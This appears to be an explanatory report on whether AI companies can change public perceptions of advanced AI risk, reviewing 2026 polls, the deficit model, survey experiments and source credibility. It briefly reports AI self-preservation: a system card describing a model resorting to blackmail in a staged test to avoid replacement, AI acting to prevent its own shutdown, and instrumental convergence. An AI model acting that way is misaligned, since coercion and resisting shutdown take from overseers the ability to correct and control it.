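# Can AI developers change how the public sees the risks of advanced AI?

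## What developers tell the public, and what the public already thinks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) try to shape what people believe about it. They buy advertisements, offer free courses and publish long safety reports, and their executives give interviews about what the technology may do to the world. Some of this is ordinary marketing, and some of it concerns advanced AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from very capable AI systems, including catastrophic misuse and loss of human control over the systems. Existential risk is the part of this risk that threatens human survival or would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers have studied for decades whether an industry can change how the public sees the dangers of its products, mostly with nuclear power, biotechnology and tobacco, and more recently with AI.

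AI developers are unusual among these industries because they often call their own product dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman were both asking for slower development of the technology their companies sell, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Axios (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argued that almost any pitch from such a company sounds suspicious, because promises of transformation don't match what most people get out of a chatbot, and talk of catastrophe raises the question of why the company is building the technology at all. The warnings can also be read as commercial, since a firm that calls its product dangerous implies that only a few firms can handle it. Axios (2026) noted in *AI CEOs are scaring America* that this helps with investors and frightens customers.

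Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Politico poll two weeks earlier, reported by Anadolu Agency, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many people therefore seem to distrust these executives but still think their warnings are sincere.

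### Four kinds of communication

Developer-led public education is any effort by a company that builds AI, or a group it funds, to inform or persuade the public about AI. It comes in four kinds.

- **Advertising.** Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 that mocked the idea of advertisements inside chatbots and promised none in its own, Claude.
- **Courses.** OpenAI Academy gives free lessons in how to use AI.
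- **Published safety reports.** The main type is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, safety tests and known faults. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, told readers that the model had resorted to blackmail in a staged test to avoid replacement.
- **Statements by executives or staff.** In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote publicly that AI could kill all humans.

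The boundary of the last kind is unclear. Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Coxon was attacking the company, so that warning falls outside the definition. Hubinger still works there, and it is harder to settle whether the post was the company's message or one employee's opinion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a public that was also split, seeing either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing before a share sale. People who take employees' posts as company messages will react to them as such, so it makes sense to count them.

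### What "perception" covers

Risk perception is how likely and how serious people think a harm is, and how much they worry about it. A person may worry a great deal about something they think is improbable. A message may also change salience (how high an issue ranks among the problems people think matter most), support for policy, and trust in the companies, which are not risk perception in this strict sense.

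People reading AI polls most often go wrong on salience, or how highly voters rank the issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% called human extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% did the first but not the second, only about 2% did both. So about one in thirteen of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of the others. These ratios are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that voters who thought extinction likely were barely more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

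"Don't care" is too strong, and I think most survey researchers would object to it, because a respondent who can name only two issues may pick the cost of living and one other and still care about a third.

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, found the same pattern in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, although no other issue had gained more importance over the year.

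### Raising concern, lowering it, or getting it right

An educator may want people to worry more, to worry less, or to hold more accurate beliefs, and these aims can conflict. A course that teaches a frightened student how widely experts disagree may leave the student less worried and with more accurate beliefs, but someone who wanted more public alarm would consider it a failure.

It is hard to judge whether a lesson makes people's beliefs about existential risk more accurate, because there is no agreed right answer to measure them against. Hubinger puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios. Amodei's figure is 25%, but for things going very badly, a broader outcome than extinction. These estimates don't share an outcome or a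 deadline, and they all come from people who take the danger seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. A lesson that raised a student's estimate from 1% to 15% would make it more accurate if Hubinger is right, but less accurate if LeCun is.

Polling experts doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on the topic. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of US adults. If expert opinion is the standard, the public is too pessimistic about AI in medical care.

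Survey answers about AI can be scored as right or wrong only when they concern things researchers have already observed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what American adults know about current systems. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The choice of questions still affects the results, since a company could write an equally factual quiz about AI's medical benefits and find that people underrate those.

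### Opinion in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In the results released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and headlines reported the combined 73%. The other answers, not so concerned and not concerned at all, totaled 25%. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Making developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down, was supported by 86% and opposed by 9%.

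Other polls from the same weeks had similar results. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the longest series of results. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. The share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%, and the share equally concerned and excited fell from 45% to 37%.

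Britain looks similar to the United States on trust. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2 October 2026) covers polling in which three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Not every country shares American attitudes. In 2025 survey data that Stanford HAI collected from over 30 countries, people in Indonesia and China were highly optimistic about AI. People in Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement with all kinds of statements, which may reflect how they answer agree-or-disagree questions as much as what they think of AI.

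### How wording moves the numbers

Three American polls from 2026 asked about the end of humanity and got very different shares.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico poll in Anadolu Agency, 13–15 September | The risk that AI could destroy humanity is "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
| The same poll | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
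| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Some of the spread may reflect a real change in opinion between June and September, but the polls could differ without one. Someone who puts the odds of extinction at 15% would reasonably say that extinction is not likely, that the risk is moderate, and that they are very concerned. That person would count as worried in two of the polls and unworried in the other. Quinnipiac's question also contains both "could" and "potentially", so agreeing with it commits a respondent to very little.

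Offering a middle option matters just as much. In March Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. In May Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did, leaving 39% for harm and 9% for good. The middle option drew 16 points from harm and 25 from good. Blue Rose, too, found 18% of people optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society under one wording and 44% optimistic about its future development under another, while pessimists made up 39% and 41%. Favourable opinion of AI seems to depend more on how the question is asked than unfavourable opinion does, which matters to a company hoping to build on it.

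Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The title slightly overstates the case, because Navigator Research asked people on 1–5 October whether their view of AI was favourable or unfavourable, and 46% said favourable and 45% unfavourable (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026). Roser included only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, and excluded opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He had good reason to exclude them, since an opt-in poll once found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew's random panel got 3% on the same question.

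Support for policy falls when the question includes a cost or a competing goal. When Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, 86% still supported safety standards. But *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% chose strict regulation in an August Rutgers survey when the alternative was minimal regulation to promote innovation. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause.

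### What a poll can show, and what takes an experiment

A poll estimates how many people would give a particular answer to a particular question at a particular time. Its margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not errors from bad wording or a skewed panel. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an even split of opinion, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). For the 2,064 people in the Politico poll, that is 2.2 percentage points, which matches the pollster's figure. AP-NORC reported 2.9 points for a slightly larger sample because it also allows for the uncertainty that weighting adds.

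Polls are also poor at showing causes. Americans viewed AI more favourably in October than in Navigator's September survey, which found 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable. Between the two polls, they saw executives' warnings, news of AI agents going rogue, and a midterm election campaign, and comparing the polls can't show how much each contributed to the change.

A survey experiment can measure whether a message changes people's views, because it randomly assigns people to different messages and compares their answers afterwards. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 2,000 people into two groups. One group reads a short statement by an AI company's chief executive about loss of control, and the other reads a text of equal length about gardening. When asked the same question afterwards, 52% of the first group and 46% of the second say they are worried. Chance aside, the groups differ only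 in what they read, so the best estimate of the statement's effect is 6 points, with a margin of about 4.4 points either way. The second group's answers suggest that 54% of people would not be worried without the statement, so it persuaded about 11% of those it could still convince. This percentage is called the persuasion rate. A third group that reads the same words under a university scientist's name would separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message.

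The method is already routine in politics. Blue Rose pooled such experiments on more than a thousand social media videos to measure how much each one raised support for Democrats. But participants read what researchers give them, whereas most people scroll past a company's essay and never open its system card. Participants also usually answer within minutes, before friends, news or a rival's message can undo the effect. The results still depend on the wording of the question, since an experiment may find a shift when people are asked about their "concern" but none when they are asked about top issues.

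## Does knowing more change what people think?

Companies that want to correct public opinion often begin by explaining their technology. They assume that people disagree with experts because they lack information and will agree once they have it. Researchers who study the public understanding of science call this assumption the deficit model. It appealed to scientists and governments in the 1980s, when Europeans and Americans seemed to be growing sceptical of science and researchers feared for their funding.

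In this model, information has to increase people's knowledge, and that knowledge then has to change their attitudes. Either step can fail. Someone may watch a video about AI and remember none of it, or remember all of it without changing their attitudes.

Most studies test only part of the chain from information to knowledge to attitudes. Surveys compare people's existing knowledge with their existing attitudes, so they can't show whether a campaign could have taught that knowledge. Experiments give people information and then ask for their opinions, often without checking what they learned.

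### What quiz scores predict

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, carried out the broadest test of whether better-informed people think more highly of science. Published papers can be a biased sample, because journals prefer positive findings, so the researchers went back to the raw data of 193 national surveys from 40 countries, dating from 1989 to 2004. Each survey contained a short quiz (true or false: lasers work by focusing sound waves) and questions about attitudes. For each one, the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

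attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The key number, b₁, is the difference in attitude that goes with a difference in knowledge between people of the same age, gender and education. Both are measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around the average. Many surveys covered several topics, so there were 499 estimates of b₁ to average.

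The average correlation between quiz scores and favourable attitudes was 0.08. Someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean on the quiz, higher than 84% of the population, would therefore be expected to have a more favourable attitude than about 53% of it. The researchers called the link "shallow but broad". It was small but varied little between countries, and it stayed above zero when they added 200 invented results of exactly zero to check whether surveys they had missed could have erased it.

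Even if knowledge causes all of this difference, a campaign that raised the average person's knowledge by half a standard deviation would shift attitudes by only 0.04 standard deviations, and a gain in knowledge that large would be remarkable. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, that shift in attitudes is about 1.6 percentage points, less than the margin of error of a typical national poll.

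The link between knowledge and attitudes varies widely by topic, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the expected link for each topic and kind of quiz, calculated by adding the coefficients that Allum and colleagues reported.

| Attitude toward | Quiz on general science | Quiz on biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
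| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

Knowledge goes with approval of science in general, but its link with approval of disputed technologies varies, contrary to the usual summary that it does little for them. General knowledge made practically no difference to approval of genetically modified food. For nuclear power, which is as disputed as any technology, the link was statistically indistinguishable from the one for science in general. The estimate for genetic medicine looks higher, but it is too imprecise to tell whether the link is stronger.

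For genetically modified food, knowledge of the particular subject seems to matter more than general knowledge. The researchers wrote that using a biology quiz restored the link between knowledge and attitudes to about its usual level, but by their own coefficients it reaches only half of the 0.14 found for science in general. This suggests that people's views of AI would follow their knowledge of AI more closely than their knowledge of physics, but still not very closely.

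The negative figure for environmental science shows a problem with the deficit model, which tends to treat favourable attitudes as accurate ones. One statement on the environmental science scale was that modern science will solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life. Agreeing counted as a favourable attitude, but a well-informed person has good reason to disagree. A company would make the same mistake if it judged its lessons about AI by how much more favourably people saw AI afterwards.

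Better-informed people may also hold firmer views. Allum and colleagues describe earlier British research by Martin and Tait, who found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology were often strongly for or against it. Averaging the two groups' views in a survey would make knowledge appear to have no effect, although it may have helped people in both groups make up their minds.

None of these surveys can show cause and effect. People who like science read more about it, so the liking may come first. Allum and colleagues deliberately offered no causal explanation. A few years earlier, two of them had tested the deficit model in *Science in society* (Sturgis and Allum, 2004), together with its main rival, the view that people judge science by their own circumstances and local experience. They concluded that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes but interacts with other influences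 in a complex way. If that is right, the same lesson could change attitudes in one audience but not in another.

### The same facts, read through different values

An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, showed how that can happen. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about the subject. They measured each person's values, such as whether they favoured free enterprise and established authority or equality and collective responsibility. Some participants then read a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits, and the others read nothing about either.

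People with opposite values held similar opinions of nanotechnology if they had read nothing, but their opinions split if they had read the balanced account. Among those who had read it, people who favoured free enterprise and authority saw more benefit, and people who favoured equality and collective responsibility saw more risk. They had all read the same text, so the difference must have come from the readers themselves. Polls at the time had found that people familiar with nanotechnology liked it more, and some observers expected support to grow as the public learned. The experiment did not support that expectation. A more likely explanation of the polls is that people who like technology seek out news about it.

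However, nanotechnology did not become a culturally divisive issue. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and science literacy were more divided along political or religious lines about stem cells, human evolution and climate change, but found little such division about nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Perhaps a text read in an experiment can divide people by their values, but the division lasts only if politicians and the media keep telling each side which view belongs to it.

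It is unclear how learning more about advanced AI will affect public opinion. If its risks became a partisan issue, the best-informed people might be the most divided, and a developer's educational material would give both sides more arguments. So far, large majorities agree on some points, such as having independent safety standards for developers. Building a widely shared understanding early may be easier than correcting views later, though no experiment on AI has tested this directly.

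### What the evidence leaves standing

Many science communicators came to dismiss any attempt simply to inform people because the deficit model had failed. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, argue that the evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They say the research shows only that one kind of knowledge (textbook science) is weakly related to one kind of attitude (approval of science). There is substantial evidence that other information does affect beliefs and feelings, even when the audience can't answer back. This includes information about risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, what the audience can do itself, and whether the people involved deserve trust.

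This reply is strong because the quizzes in those national surveys contain almost nothing that bears on a decision. Knowing that lasers don't focus sound waves gives nobody a reason to want more or fewer nuclear power stations, but knowing how often reactors have failed and how many people died does give them a reason. Much of what AI developers publish on risk is also direct information about danger. For example, Anthropic reported that one of its models resorted to blackmail in a staged test, and a reader can be alarmed by that without understanding neural networks.

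The reply has limits. Besley and Yeo show that one-way communication can work, but not that a particular company's communication does. A message about risk may change feelings because readers trust its source, and the public's low trust in AI companies is a separate obstacle. Some researchers would also rather let people discuss a technology than lecture them about it. But the old finding that science quiz scores barely predict attitudes doesn't mean a developer can't change how people see AI risk by describing it.

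### Does understanding AI make people trust it?

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran a survey experiment in March and April 2024 with 1,491 members of a panel chosen to represent American adults. They randomly assigned half to read three short news items about AI: the language abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a program that detects cervical cancer from images, and chatbots that people treat as romantic partners. The other half read about non-AI science in the same fields: how babies learn language from rhythm, a treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each item, participants rated how much they trusted the advance.

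Trust was lower for the AI items in all three fields, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

The title overstates what the experiment can show. Nikolova and Angrisani did not measure trust in AI before the reading, and every group read news, so we can't tell from the results whether AI news raised or lowered people's trust in AI. The experiment compares AI stories with other stories, which differ in more than whether they involve AI. Many readers find a romance with a chatbot sad or strange, but are unlikely to react that way to a finding about oxytocin. That difference may explain much of the gap in the dating results.

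Their analysis of why trust differed is the most useful result for assessing the deficit model. They also asked participants how well they understood each advance, how much it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and excited it made them, then estimated how much of the trust gap each answer accounted for. Self-rated understanding accounted for about 7% of the gap in language, 10% in dating and barely 1% in medicine. Excitement alone accounted for almost half of the gap in medicine, and expected benefit for about a quarter of it in dating. These estimates assume that nothing else drives both trust and the other answers, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. Still, the pattern fits Besley and Yeo's argument well, because trust was linked much more strongly to what readers felt and what they thought the technology was good for than to whether they thought they understood it.

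How much people already knew made no detectable difference to the experiment's effect either. Three quarters of the participants in the AI group put their awareness of AI developments in the bottom two of five categories, and they responded in the same way as the rest.

Studies that measure people's knowledge of AI, rather than asking them to rate it themselves, have mixed results. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across several studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. They argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that this awe makes it attractive. The effect was not explained by less-informed people being less afraid of AI. So a lesson on how AI works could make it seem less magical, and people less eager to use it, without making them more worried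 about what it might do to the world.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. It also cites two studies in which people with more technical competence or training trusted AI more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Knowing about ChatGPT is different from having studied computer science, and perceived risk, trust and willingness to use a product can change independently. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was associated with whether they had used a chatbot, how much they trusted science in general, and whether they preferred caution or unrestricted innovation.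 The last two are values or loyalties, which a course on machine learning would be unlikely to change.

### Experts are not simply better-informed citizens

The people who know most about AI are generally less worried about it than the public. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Experts thought the scenarios were more likely to come true, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public.

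This doesn't prove that education calms people down, as the deficit model would suggest. People who choose a career in AI probably liked it beforehand, so their careers may only partly explain their opinions. The experts in Brauner and colleagues' study also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than laypeople did when judging a scenario's overall value, so an expert and a layperson who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether AI is a good thing.

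Among AI experts, those more familiar with AI safety concepts also tend to worry more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked how well they knew terms from both machine learning and AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term.

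Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. This applies the deficit model to experts, except that here more information would increase alarm. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the terms. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, who knew the terms from their work.

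Field also tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning each participant one of four texts to read. In one, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. In another, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, vividly described rapid progress in the near future. The third was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading.

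Participants' concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the emotional text had about as much effect as the bland one. Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing the later answers of two groups that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for a few minutes' reading. Agreement with one statement also had little room to rise, because 77% of participants already agreed at the start that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

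Members of the public have thought less about the subject than these researchers, so their views might change more. Because their opinions are less settled, the change could also fade sooner.

### Facts about today's AI and forecasts about tomorrow's

If developers and the public disagree because the public lacks facts, a survey should find them disagreeing about what AI can do now. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to American adults and to its own staff (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). According to a Korean summary of the report (Park 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*), the public sample was 10,980 people from an online opt-in panel, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Both groups said when AI could do each of eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional.

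The staff and the public saw today's AI in much the same way but had different expectations for its future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of American workers.

The 39% excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the public depending on the question. Counting them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. The agreement about today's AI also holds only among people who had an opinion, and it concerns only tasks. The Future of Life Institute's quiz suggests that the public knows much less about how AI systems misbehave than about what they can do. That gap is probably a developer's best opportunity to inform the public.

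Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap in forecasts to experience with AI. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Few outsiders have seen a workplace like Anthropic's. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that by August interactive AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) worked six hours for every hour employees worked. People who spend the day among such programs can easily imagine them doing most of the job.

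But Anthropic's staff differ in more than experience. They chose to work at a company whose plans rest on rapid progress, and they may have held these expectations when they applied. Their forecasts could also be wrong. Nobody can check the forecasts yet, so nobody can show that a reader who doubts that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 lacks knowledge.

Forecasts still matter most for risk perception, because loss of control over very capable AI is a danger only if such AI arrives. The survey didn't ask about catastrophe, but it did ask about employment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the public adopted the staff's outlook, they could therefore become more anxious about jobs, whether or not they became more interested in the product.

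Public forecasts can shift quickly. When the polling firm asked 7,613 adults the same questions in the second half of September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The two polls don't show why.

### What developers' own courses teach

AI companies' public courses mostly teach people how to use AI. OpenAI Academy teaches people to apply the company's tools to work and study. Google's AI Essentials covers writing instructions for a chatbot and speeding up everyday tasks. Anthropic's AI Fluency course teaches students to decide which work to hand to an AI, describe it clearly, judge the result and take responsibility for it. When these courses discuss risk, they focus mainly on risks to users and their work, such as wrong answers, bias, privacy problems and overreliance. Courses that are mainly about loss of control or catastrophic misuse tend to come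 from nonprofits such as BlueDot Impact.

This choice of subject makes commercial sense and is useful to students. It also means they may learn nothing about the risks of advanced AI except what they infer from watching a capable system at work.

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to one of these courses and then measured how they saw the risks of advanced AI. The result is hard to predict. Practice with AI could raise people's estimate of what it will be able to do, as it may have done for Anthropic's staff, and so make the warnings more believable. It could equally make the technology seem ordinary, as people use it to draft letters and see it get dates wrong. Tully, Longoni and Appel's findings suggest that people would lose some of their awe of AI, and awe may increase both enthusiasm and dread.

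To find out whether a free AI course changes people's views, a company with more applicants than places could admit some by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. Enrolment figures and the opinions of satisfied graduates would not show this, because people who sign up for such a course are already interested in AI. The company would have to test what both groups knew, ask how worried they were, and ask again some months later. Otherwise it could not tell whether the lessons had failed to teach, or had taught people something that left their view of the danger unchanged.

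## Who is speaking: trust, competence and self-interest

Someone can learn everything a company teaches about AI and still reject the conclusion because of who taught it. In that case the company lacks source credibility, which is how competent and honest an audience believes a messenger is. An audience may see one of these qualities in a messenger without the other. For example, a patient may think a surgeon is brilliant but suspect that she recommends operations because she earns money from them.

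Audiences can't easily tell whether a speaker is honest, so they consider whether the speaker seems to share their values and what the speaker gains from being believed. An AI company should seem competent, because it knows its own systems better than any outsider. But its self-interest counts against it, because few speakers have more money at stake in what the public thinks of AI.

### Learning the facts and rejecting the conclusion

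Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles. The topics were whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear submarine, whether the steel industry had caused a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and the researchers varied the name printed at the end. One student might read the submarine article credited to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, and another the same text credited to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion poll, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had said so of *Pravda*.

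The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions, for a total of 244 article readings. Hovland and Weiss counted how often a student's opinion moved toward the article's position and subtracted the moves away from it. The net change was 23.0% when the article carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. But in a quiz on the contents, the students answered 84% of the questions correctly for trusted sources and 82% for distrusted ones.

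Distrust did not stop the students from learning, but it broke the deficit model's step from knowledge to attitudes.

The effect was uneven across topics. For the submarine article, the net change was 36% with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s. For the cinema article, the less trusted source did slightly better, with 17% for a movie-gossip columnist and 13% for *Fortune* magazine. Hovland and Weiss left this unexplained. Perhaps students who went to the cinema could judge that article for themselves, while nobody in the class could check a claim about naval reactors. Each figure rests on only 25 to 36 readings, so the difference between topics may also be due to chance. But if the first explanation is right, trust in the source should also matter for claims about future AI systems, since most people can't check those either.

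Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, and the gap had closed. The net change from their original opinions was about 12% for the trusted names and 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered much of the argument but had stopped connecting it with the speaker, so they no longer rejected it because of who had said it. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect.

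A distrusted AI company may not see the same effect, because AI companies probably fail a condition that Hovland and Weiss named. Their sources could plausibly have taken either side. When people closely associate a speaker with a position, thinking about the issue reminds them of the speaker, and their distrust returns. It is hard to think about AI for long without thinking of the companies that make it.

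### Speakers who argue against their own side

A statement against interest is a claim that seems to go against the speaker's own interests, and audiences tend to believe such claims more readily. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested why in a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978) describes in detail in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. Participants, who began with no strong view, then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side.

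The researchers told some participants that the speaker had past ties to industry and others that he had past ties to environmental groups. In another comparison, he addressed either the company's workers or a crowd of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

The speech persuaded people less when it was the one they would have predicted. Wood separates two reasons for this.

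- **Knowledge bias.** Readers thought that the former environmentalist was sincere, but that his background had given him a distorted picture of the facts.
- **Reporting bias.** Readers thought that the man telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear might not believe it himself.

When neither bias could explain a speech, readers concluded that the facts must have prompted it. One example was an industry man who argued for protecting the river in front of the company's workers.

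About half of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say. That clears those leaders only of reporting bias, which is saying something other than what one believes. A listener may accept that Dario Amodei means every word and still be unpersuaded, thinking that anyone who has spent years among people preparing for superhuman AI would come to believe in it.

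The advantage of arguing against one's own side also has limits. Wood notes that the predicted effects did not always appear in earlier experiments. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they had no expectations about. Wood also argues that surprise should stop helping when a claim is too far from what the listener already thinks, because the listener then finds it easier to doubt the speaker than to accept the claim. When an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four, someone who had never considered the possibility may find that hard to accept.

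Another problem is that warnings become less surprising with repetition. In May 2023 the heads of the leading labs signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which few people would have expected of them. By 2026 people had heard such warnings for three years, and they may now expect AI executives to sound alarmed.

### The same warning from different speakers

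Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic of how much a message should move a listener, depending on what the listener believes about the speaker. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real audience. The rule is:

P(high | message) = P(high) × P(message | high) ÷ [P(high) × P(message | high) + P(low) × P(message | low)]

P(high) is the listener's starting estimate of the probability that the risk from AI is high. Here it is 10%, which leaves a 90% probability that the risk is low. P(message | high) is how likely the listener thinks the speaker would be to say this if the risk were high, and P(message | low) is how likely the listener thinks that would be if the risk were low.

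Suppose an independent expert would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.2 if it were low, and a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is high. In 1,000 such cases, the expert would warn in 80 of the 100 where the risk is high and 180 of the 900 where it is low. Since 80 of those 260 warnings are right, a listener who hears the warning should now put the chance of high risk at about 31%.

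A listener might suspect that a company warns partly for publicity. On that view, the company would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk were high, as the expert would, but also with probability 0.6 if the risk were low. In 1,000 cases, that makes 80 correct warnings and 540 mistaken ones, so a warning raises the listener's probability that the risk is high only from 10% to about 13%.

| Speaker and message | Chance of the message if risk is high | Chance if risk is low | Listener's estimate afterwards |
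|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert warns | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% |
| Company that warns partly for publicity warns | 0.80 | 0.60 | 13% |
| Company that reassures in nearly every case reassures | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9% |
| The same reassuring company warns | 0.15 | 0.05 | 25% |

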